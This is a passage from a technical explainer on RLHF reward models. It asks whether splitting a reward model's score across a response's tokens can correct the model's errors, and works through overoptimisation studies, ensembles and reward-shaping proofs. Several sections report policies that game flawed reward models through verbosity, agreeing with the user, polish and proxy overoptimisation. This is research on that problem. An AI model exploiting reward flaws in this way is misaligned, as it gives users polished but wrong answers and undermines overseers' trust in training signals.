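# Can dividing a reward model's score across a response correct its errors?

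## How a reward model scores a response, and what it means to divide the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their responses. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to give any response a numerical score. The language model, called the policy, then trains to produce responses that score highly. A reward model normally gives one score to a whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time). Many methods now divide that score among tokens, sentences or reasoning steps, because this can make training faster and steadier. But reward models make mistakes, such as giving a bad response a high score. Can dividing a mistaken score correct the error, or does it only redistribute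 the error within the response?

In an invented example, a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A reads "Sydney, the radiant harbour city, is Australia's capital" and scores 0.9. Response B gives the correct answer, Canberra, in plain words and scores 0.5, though it should score higher than A. However a method divides A's 0.9, it should be judged by whether the policy ends up answering Canberra.

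### From preference pairs to a score

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard pipeline as three steps. Developers fine-tune a language model to follow instructions, then collect preference data and train a reward model on it, and finally train the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts for the reward model's data and 31,000 for the last step, and it reused the method with small changes for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one component of recipes with many more stages, notably reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

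Developers usually build the reward model from a language model. They remove the layer that predicts the next token and attach one that reads the model's internal state at the end of the response and outputs a single number. The training data contain no such numbers, only choices between responses. The bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons, which makes the chance that a judge picks A over B depend on the gap between their scores:

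$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the data, which pushes the chosen response's score above the rejected one's. For the two answers about Australia, the gap is 0.4 and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the scores predict that about 60% of judges would pick Sydney. Adding 10 to both scores would not change that prediction. Only score differences between responses to the same prompt are meaningful, so the error in A's score of 0.9 is an error relative to B's 0.5.

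A reward model might score Sydney higher because its annotators were careless, but this can also happen when they are careful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives a real pair of answers from a public dataset. Asked who the South African president was, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, warned that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The annotator sensibly preferred the second answer. But the label covers the name, length, caution and tone together, so a reward model could fit this pair by rewarding any of them.

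*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same problem more generally. Annotators see a tiny fraction of all possible prompts and responses, many different scoring functions fit what they have labelled, and almost all of those functions are wrong somewhere else. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes this as a fundamental problem of the method because it arises even when every label is correct. A reward model that scores polish too highly is also realistic. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges on responses altered to add superficial features, and the models' preference for the altered versions differed systematically from the judges'. Benchmarks now deliberately test for this error, such as with the pairs in *BiasReducer* (2026) in which the better response has the plainer style.

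### How the score trains the policy

In the last step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. This process alone can lead the policy to write strange text that happens to score well, so developers add a KL penalty, which grows with the policy's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. Training then maximises the policy's average score minus τ times that divergence, where τ sets the weight of the penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) states the exact solution to this problem. Each response's probability under the best policy is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

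Under this formula, the harm from a gap of 0.4 depends on τ. Suppose the starting model outputs Canberra 90% of the time and Sydney 10%. With τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of Sydney by e⁴, or about 55, and the fully trained policy outputs Sydney 86% of the time. With τ at 1, it does so only 14% of the time. A heavy penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy close to the starting model, but it would limit the effect of a correct reward just as much.

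In practice, training works toward that solution token by token, which makes a single score awkward to use. The reward is zero at every token until the last, which receives the whole amount. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give the example of a response that begins "Yes, Walter Elias Disney was indeed the original creator of Mickey Mouse" and scores 0.8. The invisible end-of-text token receives the full 0.8, while "Yes", which settles the answer, receives nothing. Standard training does give every token its own part of the KL penalty, which *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) writes as −β log(π/π_ref), a negative constant times the log of how much more likely the token has become since the start of training. But this term holds no information about how to raise the reward model's score, as Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense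 Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Working out which parts of a response caused its score is called credit assignment. It has long been hard when rewards are late and rare, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that Chan and colleagues cite as notorious for this problem. In language models, it gets harder as responses get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, puts a typical early RLHF response at about 500 tokens and a response to a hard competition math problem at 10,000 to over 30,000. Agents that browse or write software often pass 100,000 tokens, and if they receive only a single final score, one wrong tool call on the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of sound actions after it.

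One standard quantity in training algorithms is reward-to-go, the sum of the rewards from a given token to the end of the response. It leaves out earlier rewards because a token can only affect what follows it. When the whole score arrives at the end, reward-to-go is the same at every token, ignoring the KL term. In response A, it is 0.9 for both "Sydney" and the full stop. To tell tokens apart, an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a second network, the critic, to estimate the reward-to-go that the policy can expect from each point. A token's advantage is the change in expected total reward when the policy chooses it. Training makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

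Suppose the policy outputs "Sydney" one time in ten, and the city's name comes first in both responses. Before the first word, an accurate critic predicts a score of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. After "Sydney" it predicts 0.9, so the advantage of "Sydney" is +0.36. After "Canberra" it predicts 0.5, so the advantage of "Canberra" is −0.04. The remaining words don't change the prediction, so their advantage is zero. The credit is assigned correctly to the token where the two responses differ, but it still trains the policy to give the wrong answer.

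Other algorithms don't use a critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) sample several responses to the same prompt, compare each score with those of the group, and give every token in a response the same advantage. If the group holds just A and B, its mean is 0.7, so each token of A gets +0.2 and each token of B, including "Canberra", gets −0.2. (GRPO also divides by the spread of the scores, and RLOO compares each response only with the others; neither changes the signs.) Although this credit doesn't distinguish between tokens within a response, its direction is the same as the accurate critic's.

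### A wrong total and misplaced credit

The two calculations separate faults that discussions of dense reward often treat as one. One fault is a wrong total, as when the reward model scores the Sydney response above the Canberra response. The other is misplaced credit, where the total is right but training rewards tokens that had nothing to do with it. *RLHF Deciphered* lists the first as misgeneralisation of the reward model and the second as delayed, sparse feedback. According to the paper, sparse feedback makes training harder and increases the number of samples it needs, while misgeneralisation limits the result, because the trained policy "can only be as good (or bad) as the reward signal".

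If the scores were swapped, so that Canberra correctly got 0.9 and Sydney 0.5, and the Canberra response ended with "Hope that helps!", a method that gives all tokens equal credit would reward the pleasantry along with the city. More samples would correct much of this misplaced credit, because the same pleasantry also appears at the end of bad responses, where it is penalized. Over many samples, the rewards and penalties for it tend to cancel, while the credit for "Canberra" accumulates. Better credit assignment reaches the same result with fewer samples. With the original scores, however, more samples only reinforce the preference for Sydney.

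Much of the enthusiasm for dense reward comes from settings where there is little doubt about the total reward. Zhang's survey covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026. Of the 56 it classes as core methods, 21 concern reasoning and 31 concern agents. In both fields, the final reward is often a check that the answer is correct or the task complete. Speeding up training in these fields shows that a method assigns credit well, but it is weak evidence that the method would help when a reward model scores polished responses too highly.

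### Three families of dense reward

A dense reward is any reward that arrives during the response and not only at its end. *ARCA* (2026) sorts dense-reward methods by mechanism into learned estimators of token or step rewards, token-level critics, and algorithms that redistribute a final score. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (2026) separates methods that collect denser supervision from methods that infer token rewards from judgements of whole responses, which is closer to the distinction used here. This report groups methods by what they keep fixed and what information they add, because that helps show whether a wrong total can change. There are three such families, and the answer is not the same for all three.

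**Dividing a fixed score.** The reward model stays as it is, and the method spreads its score over the response so that the parts add up to the total, or to the total minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Chan and colleagues divide by the reward model's attention weights, Li and colleagues by how its score changes as the response grows. The approach is still current. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) splits each sentence's reward among its tokens with the sum preserved and the reward model untouched. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) works on advantages instead of rewards, with the same constraint: a response keeps its total credit and only the placement changes. Response A's 0.9 could go, for instance, in any of these ways:

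| Division of A's score | "Sydney," | "the radiant harbour city," | "is Australia's capital" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Evenly | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Mostly to the polish | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Against the false name | −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The bottom row gives "Sydney" a penalty of −0.5, but this doesn't correct the error. The scores must still add up to 0.9, so the rest of the response receives 1.4. Reward-to-go from the first word is 0.9 in every row, so an algorithm that uses it to evaluate the choice of city will still rate Sydney above Canberra, which gets 0.5.

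**Relearning part scores from the same labels.** Developers can use the judgements of whole responses they already have to train a new model that scores tokens or steps. Reinforced Token Optimization, which *ARCA* describes, takes its token rewards from a model trained directly on the preference pairs. Lambert describes another type, the outcome reward model, which learns to predict at every token whether the response will end in a correct answer. Its training copies the response's single label onto each token. The new scores need not add up to the old total, so Sydney could score below Canberra. If it does, that is because the new model generalises differently from the same evidence, since no annotator has marked which words were false.

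Some methods add new information by having a person or a model judge the parts of a response. A process reward model learns from labels on each step of reasoning, commonly "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect", and other methods collect human feedback on each sentence. If a judge marks "Sydney" as false, that mark adds information that was missing from the 0.9 score, and a reward built on it can rank the responses correctly. Chan and colleagues note that this requires much more detailed human feedback. The new judgements can also have errors of their own, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

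Zhang argues that process reward models are a form of credit assignment, another way to break a final reward into steps. That fairly describes what they do during training, but it doesn't explain where their scores come from, which isn't always obvious from the name either. Lambert explains that developers can label a step without anyone reading it, by having a model continue from that step many times and checking how the attempts turn out. The added information then comes from the extra attempts and the checker, so it is only as reliable as the check.

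## Measured errors in learned reward models

To measure a reward model's error, researchers need to know what score each response deserved. A training run produces far more responses than people can judge, so most experiments treat the scores of a larger reward model, called the gold reward model, as the truth. The experimenters label pairs of responses with the gold model, train a smaller "proxy" reward model on those labels, and optimise a policy against the proxy. At any point, they can score the policy's responses with both models and measure how much the scores differ.

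### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold model, which came from the InstructGPT work, had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had from 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs and always marked the response it scored higher as preferred, so the labels contained no random mistakes. Gao and colleagues then optimised against each proxy using PPO and, separately, best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

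Both ways, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score went on rising. This is overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple curves fit the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

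Here α sets how quickly the true score improves at the start and β sets how quickly the improvement fades. Each method has its own values of α and β. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at e times that distance. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

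Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty made training settle at an earlier point on the curve but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, so it worked like stopping early. (The team warned that this result might depend on their training settings.)

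Methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, follow a similar curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated GPT-4's judgements as the truth and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### Random noise and systematic error

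The fall in the gold score is informative about what kind of mistake the proxy makes. Suppose its only fault were random noise, so that each proxy score was the true score plus an independent random amount. Picking high proxy scores would then partly mean picking lucky noise. If the true scores and the noise both follow normal distributions, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true gain is

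$$\text{true gain} = \text{proxy gain} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, the true score rises by half of every gain in the proxy score, so it never falls. The measured gold score did fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, where the link between proxy and gold scores weakens.

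Their example is length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model could learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy trained on it would keep adding words after they had stopped helping. The team reported seeing this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where optimised policies wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, still list verbosity among the surface features that policies exploit, along with agreeing with the user and inflated politeness. They attribute this to the reward model compressing many qualities into one number, which preserves easily detected features such as length better than it preserves truthfulness.

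*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* added a length correction to the training objective. This changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but overoptimisation remained and may have worsened. The same experiments found that smaller models, and models held to a smaller KL budget, extrapolated more strongly on length. Length errors are also hard to correct with any method that assigns credit to words, because a response can be too long without containing a wrong word.

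### More comparisons and more reward models

If the proxy errs where it lacks training data, more data should help. Gao and colleagues found that it did, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, regardless of model size. They could not find a simple formula for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a law for how the gain from optimizing a proxy reward model's score grows with the proxy's training data. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The largest gain in gold score that a proxy could deliver grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest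 proxy, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0%, too close to tell the two apart for that proxy. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

Random labelling mistakes did not change the pattern much. Drawing labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula flipped about a third of them, and the same curve still fitted well. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that imitates KL-penalised training, not actual reinforcement learning.

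They also proved an upper limit. If true scores have standard deviation σ, the policy may move a KL divergence of K from its starting point, and any given response suits a prompt with probability p, then

$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit holds for any way of choosing responses from those comparisons, however the reward model is fitted, so it would also apply to a method that divided the resulting scores among tokens. But the proof assumes that the true scores of different responses are independent, so a comparison between two responses gives no information about a third. Real reward models generalise between similar responses and start from language models that already encode a good deal of knowledge, so the formula is better evidence about the rate of improvement than about an absolute ceiling.

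Collecting new comparisons from the policy as it changes may help more than using a larger fixed set. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve that splitting a run into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add βd log k to the final gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, which they did not test.

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust scores on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for variance. In some runs, they also mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree about that much.

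In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the plain mean still overoptimised, but the two cautious rules did not. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

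The example of Australia's capital shows how taking the mean differs from taking the lowest score. Suppose that four of the five models score the polished Sydney response at 0.9 and the fifth scores it at 0.4, while all five give the plain Canberra response 0.5. Sydney's mean is 0.8, so the false answer still ranks higher, but its lowest score is 0.4, so under that rule Canberra ranks first. Taking the lowest score corrects the ranking because it changes the response's total score, which dividing a fixed score does not do. It works only if at least one model avoids the mistake. If all five learned from the same data that polish is good, the lowest score is wrong too.

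### Accuracy and the spread of scores

Benchmarks mostly grade reward models by ranking accuracy, the share of examples in which the reward model scores the preferred response above the others. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are, which matters for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the variance of a reward model's scores over the responses that the policy is likely to write. A reward model that scores Canberra at 0.501 and Sydney at 0.500 ranks them correctly, but the gap is 400 times smaller than the mistaken gap of 0.4 and the variance is 160,000 times smaller, so the policy gets almost no push in either direction.

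Razin and colleagues proved that the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the variance of the reward model's scores, across the policy's responses, to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for any true reward, however accurate the reward model is. The same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly identical scores to another's, because one policy may often write responses that the other never writes.

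In one experiment, a language model of 2.8 billion parameters was trained against several reward models, with a gold model's scores treated as the true ones. One of the reward models was the gold model itself with the gaps between its scores compressed. It ranked every pair correctly, but its scores had a variance of only 0.111. A proxy trained on the policy's own outputs had an accuracy of 66% on such outputs and a variance of 0.630. The gold score rose much more slowly when the language model was trained on the compressed model than on less accurate ones. During the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even raised the gold score faster than training on the gold model directly.

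After one pass, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the rise in gold score. Accuracy on a standard dataset had a correlation of −0.51, though the sample was small and included a model built to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy mattered more as training went on, because with a proxy the gold score levelled off sooner and could then fall.

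This complicates any comparison of dense-reward methods that stops early, because a stronger training signal can make the true score rise faster at first even if the reward model's ranking errors are unchanged.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which mistakes matter at all. They define a reward error as any case where the proxy reward of a response differs from its true reward, and they sort errors by their effect on how fast the true reward rises during training. Their analysis follows a simplified policy on a single prompt, with exact gradients instead of samples. The policy holds one number for each response, its logit, and turns the logits into probabilities. If the responses are unrelated, so that training on one has no direct effect on another's logit, the logit z of response y changes at the rate

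$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y) - V\bigr)$$

where π(y) is the response's current probability, r(y) its proxy score and V the policy's average proxy score. The bracket is the response's advantage. A response gains ground only if it scores above the current average, and it gains slowly if the policy rarely writes it. The classification follows from these two factors.

| Type | When it occurs | Effect on training |
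|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A bad response scores above the best one | The policy can end up writing the bad response |
| Harmful | A bad response scores above the policy's average but below the best response, and starts out more probable than the best | The policy can stall on the bad response |
| Benign | A wrongly scored response, other than the best one, scores below the policy's starting average | The response generally loses probability anyway |
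| Benign | The policy is very unlikely to write the wrongly scored response | The error has little effect over a limited amount of training |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response, more probable than the best one, scores too low | The policy avoids stalling on the mediocre response |

Some errors in a reward model can help training. In one of the team's simulations, the correct reward is 1 for the best response, 0.8 for a mediocre one and −1 for all others, and the policy starts out much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best. Trained on these correct rewards, the policy first puts nearly all its probability on the mediocre response. Its average reward is then close to 0.8 and the best response has become very rare, so the policy improves very slowly. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Shang and colleagues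 proved that the delay caused by the correct rewards can be arbitrarily long when the best response starts out rare enough.

This result depends on how the responses are related. If the model represents the mediocre and best responses very similarly, learning the mediocre one helps it learn the best one, so giving the mediocre response a low score could harm training.

The team also tested this on a real task, where the policy could stall by earning only partial credit. They trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to satisfy two constraints at once (for example, one constraint was to start the response with a verb). One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and the other gave 1 only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, the policy could learn only the easy one under partial credit. Under the all-or-nothing reward, it learned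 both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. Partial credit changes the total reward a response receives here, which can help or hurt learning.

### Following one mistaken score through training

Under these conditions, suppose the reward model scores the Sydney response at 0.9 and the Canberra response at 0.5, and the policy writes Sydney one time in ten and Canberra otherwise. In a method such as GRPO with groups of eight samples, about 57% of groups will contain a Sydney response. In the other groups, every response gets the same score, so none scores above the group's average and the mistaken score has no effect.

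When Sydney does appear, training raises its probability. With exact gradients and no KL penalty, the equation above gives a simple rate of growth for p, the probability of Sydney:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 0.8\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Sydney's probability grows slowly while Sydney is rare, fastest when the policy is evenly split, and slowly again once Sydney dominates. From one in a thousand, Sydney takes about 76 times as long to reach an even split as it does from one in ten, and at first fewer than 1% of groups contain it. A run that ends early might never show the error. This is the second benign case in the table, but it is temporary. Shang and colleagues can guarantee a negligible effect only below a starting probability that shrinks exponentially with the length of training.

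A third response gives the correct answer in polished words and scores 1.0. If the policy already writes it 90% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its average score is 0.97. Sydney's 0.9 is now below average, so training makes Sydney less likely. The reward model still wrongly ranks Sydney above plain Canberra, but the mistake is harmless here.

Suppose instead that the policy produces the polished correct response 1% of the time, Sydney 10% and plain Canberra 89%. The average reward is then 0.545. The polished response has the larger advantage, but Sydney's logit rises about eight times as fast because the policy produces it ten times as often. The policy moves towards Sydney first and may stay there for a long time, even though the reward model scores a correct answer highest.

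In all of these cases, the outcome depended on the response's total score, the policy's average total score and each response's initial probability. Dividing a fixed score among the tokens changes none of these.

### A measure that ignores harmless mistakes

Ranking accuracy counts the Sydney mistake against the reward model in every one of these cases. Shang and colleagues proposed a harm-aware accuracy that forgives it when the wrongly favoured response scores below the policy's average. An example counts as correct if

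$$\max_k r(y_k^-) < \max\{\,r(y^+),\ \bar V\,\}$$

where y⁺ is the preferred response, the y⁻ are the rejected ones and V̄ is an estimate of the policy's average score, which the evaluator gets by sampling from the policy. With an average of 0.97, the comparison of Sydney (0.9) and plain Canberra (0.5) passes. With an average of 0.54 it fails.

The team tested the measure by training four language models against each of 13 public reward models, using a separate reward model as the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its rank correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable responses did not consistently help. Four of the reward models show how hard prediction is:

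| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | OLMo-2-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.864 | +0.376 | +0.278 | +0.236 | +2.187 |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 0.850 | +0.457 | +0.374 | +0.218 | +2.257 |
| internlm2-1_8b-reward | 0.828 | −1.945 | +0.220 | +0.281 | −0.969 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.778 | +0.403 | +0.329 | +0.275 | +2.011 |

The four columns on the right give the change in true reward after training each language model. The third reward model greatly reduced the true reward for two of the language models but was the best of all 13 for another. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict the reductions. For Llama-3.2-1B, this reward model's harm-aware accuracy was 0.850, the same as that of another that raised the true reward by 0.389. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 but did better than the most accurate one on three of the four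 language models.

These accuracies were measured on the prompts used in training. The same 13 reward models agreed with the gold ranking on 39% to 74% of examples in RewardBench 2, a recent public benchmark that the team relabelled with its own gold model. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted results after training much less well than accuracy on the training prompts did. A low benchmark score shows that a reward model makes many mistakes, but not whether a particular policy will produce the responses that trigger them.

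### When false positives outweigh true ones

For rewards that only pass or fail a response, there is a sharper condition. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied training with an unreliable checker. The checker passes good responses at one rate, the true-positive rate, and bad responses at another, the false-positive rate. The difference between them is Youden's index, J. In the simplest version of their model, under GRPO, the probability p of a bad response changes at the rate

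$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(p) the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything in the formula except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If the checker passes good responses more often than bad ones, bad responses die out. If the rates are equal, the policy drifts without learning, and if bad responses pass more often, they take over. A KL penalty replaces total collapse with a stable mixture, but when J is negative that mixture still contains more bad responses than the starting policy produced.

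Rad and colleagues checked this by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipping the unit test results. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training. It reached 20.8% after training with a perfect checker and 18.6% with J at 0.7. It ended at 13.4% with J at 0 and fell to 0.16% with J at −0.1.

The paper concludes that noise with a positive J slows learning without changing the final result. The runs ended after 1,410 steps, before converging, so the experiment supports the prediction about direction much better than the one about the final result.

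The paper also compares two kinds of error at J = 0.3. The model ended at 16.0% with a checker that made only false negatives and at 14.6% with one that made only false positives. The paper links this to its formula for the last stage of learning, but that formula favours the checker with only false positives, which did worse. The equation above explains the result better. If every problem began at the average success rate, σ(p) would be less than half as large with only false negatives as with only false positives, so learning would start more than twice as fast.

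A reward model's preference for polish is a more serious error than randomly flipped test results, because it rewards particular bad responses every time, whereas random flips affect all bad responses equally often. The equation applies to each prompt separately, so a good average doesn't prevent failures on individual prompts. For example, a reward model with a J of 0.7 across all prompts might still pass every Sydney response and fail every plain Canberra one on the question about Australia. J on that prompt is −1, so further training makes the false answer more likely.

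## What the proofs show about dividing a fixed score

Several papers that divide a reward model's score among tokens prove that the division leaves the best policy unchanged. They present this as reassurance that a denser reward won't change what the policy finally learns. But it also means that dividing a wrong score can't correct it. If the best policy under the original score answers Sydney, so does the best policy under the divided score. The proofs differ in their assumptions, though, and some papers claim more than they prove.

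### Shaping with a potential

Most of these proofs rest on a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) published in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They studied reward shaping, in which a designer adds extra rewards to guide a learner before the real reward arrives. Shaping can go wrong. In a well-known case from 1998, an agent received extra reward while learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward repeatedly. Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards can't change the best policy if they have the form

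$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s is the state before an action and s′ is the state after it. The potential Φ can be any function of the state. The discount factor γ, from 0 to 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. In RLHF, γ is usually 1, so the extra reward is the change in potential. A cyclist gains reward by moving toward the goal and loses the same amount by moving away, so riding in a loop earns no extra reward.

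The proof is short when γ is 1. Let s₀ be the prompt and s_T the finished response after T tokens. The extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_{t-1})\bigr] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential of every finished response is zero, shaping subtracts Φ(s₀) from the total, and that amount is the same for every response to the prompt. The sum also works from any point in the middle. From state s_t onwards, the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s_t) whatever the policy writes next, so they lower the reward-to-go of every possible next token by the same amount. The ranking of those tokens stays as it was.

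The condition on finished responses is easy to overlook. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of zero and a potential of 1,000. With a starting potential of zero and γ = 1, a shaped learner receives 110 for the first ending and 1,000 for the second, so it prefers the second even though its original reward is zero. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops.

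The theorem covers more than the best policy. The course notes *Reward Shaping* prove a version for tasks of fixed length in which the value of each state falls by Φ(s) under every policy. Shaping therefore can't change which of two half-trained policies earns more on average, but it can change the speed of learning. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) recommend a potential close to the best policy's expected return from each state, and say that a terrible potential can slow learning and waste exploration.

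Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Extra rewards that don't have this form change the best policy in at least one environment, though not necessarily in every one. Text generation is an unusually simple environment, because each token leads to exactly one next state and the policy never returns to an earlier state. A division without a potential might be harmless there, but showing that would require a different argument.

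### Rewards with the same total

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, supply such an argument. They call two tasks return-equivalent if the tasks differ only in their rewards and every policy earns the same expected total in both, counted from the start. The tasks are strictly return-equivalent if every single episode has the same total. Any division that preserves a response's total score meets the strict condition. Writing J(π) for the average total of policy π, R(y) for the score of response y and r′ for the divided rewards,

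$$J'(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t r'_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[R(y)\bigr] = J(\pi)$$

Every policy has the same average total reward whether the score is divided or not, so the same policies are optimal. The argument doesn't require a potential function, and a token's share can depend on anything, including later text. But the argument compares policies only by their total reward from the start of the response, so unlike the theorem of Ng and colleagues, it doesn't guarantee anything about reward-to-go at a token in the middle.

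Arjona-Medina and colleagues also worked out which division is best for learning. It pays each action the change in the expected total, so that no further reward is expected afterwards:

$$\mathbb{E}[r'_t] = Q(s_t, a_t) - Q(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

where Q is the total that the policy can expect after taking action a in state s. They compare this to a watch repairer deciding whether a repair will pay. If the repairer has already added the average delivery cost to the repair cost, the decision no longer requires waiting to see what delivery costs.

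This ideal division does not correct a wrong score. For the policy that answers Sydney one time in ten, it assigns +0.36 to "Sydney" and −0.04 to "Canberra", the same as the advantages calculated earlier with an accurate critic. It correctly identifies the city name as the decisive word, but still rewards the false answer.

In practice, RUDDER trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final total at every step, and rewards each step with the change in that prediction. A correction at the end makes up any difference between the predicted and true totals. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also considered measuring each step's contribution with integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation. They preferred using differences between predictions because the other two methods use information from later in the episode, which can make the rewards highly variable. They also warned that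 any redistribution may introduce spurious rewards, for example when a prediction changes but the true expectation does not. RUDDER learned faster than a PPO baseline in 32 of 52 Atari games and slower in the other 20. These experiments used the game's own score as the total, so they tested how fast RUDDER learns, not whether it can correct a faulty reward.

### Three formulas for dividing a reward model's score

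The formulas for the three methods below omit the prompt, which is the same throughout.

Attention Based Credit (ABC), by Chan and colleagues, uses the attention weights in the reward model's last layer. These weights set how much the model draws on each token when it computes the final score. ABC averages them over the layer's attention heads and rescales them to add up to one over the response. Token t then receives

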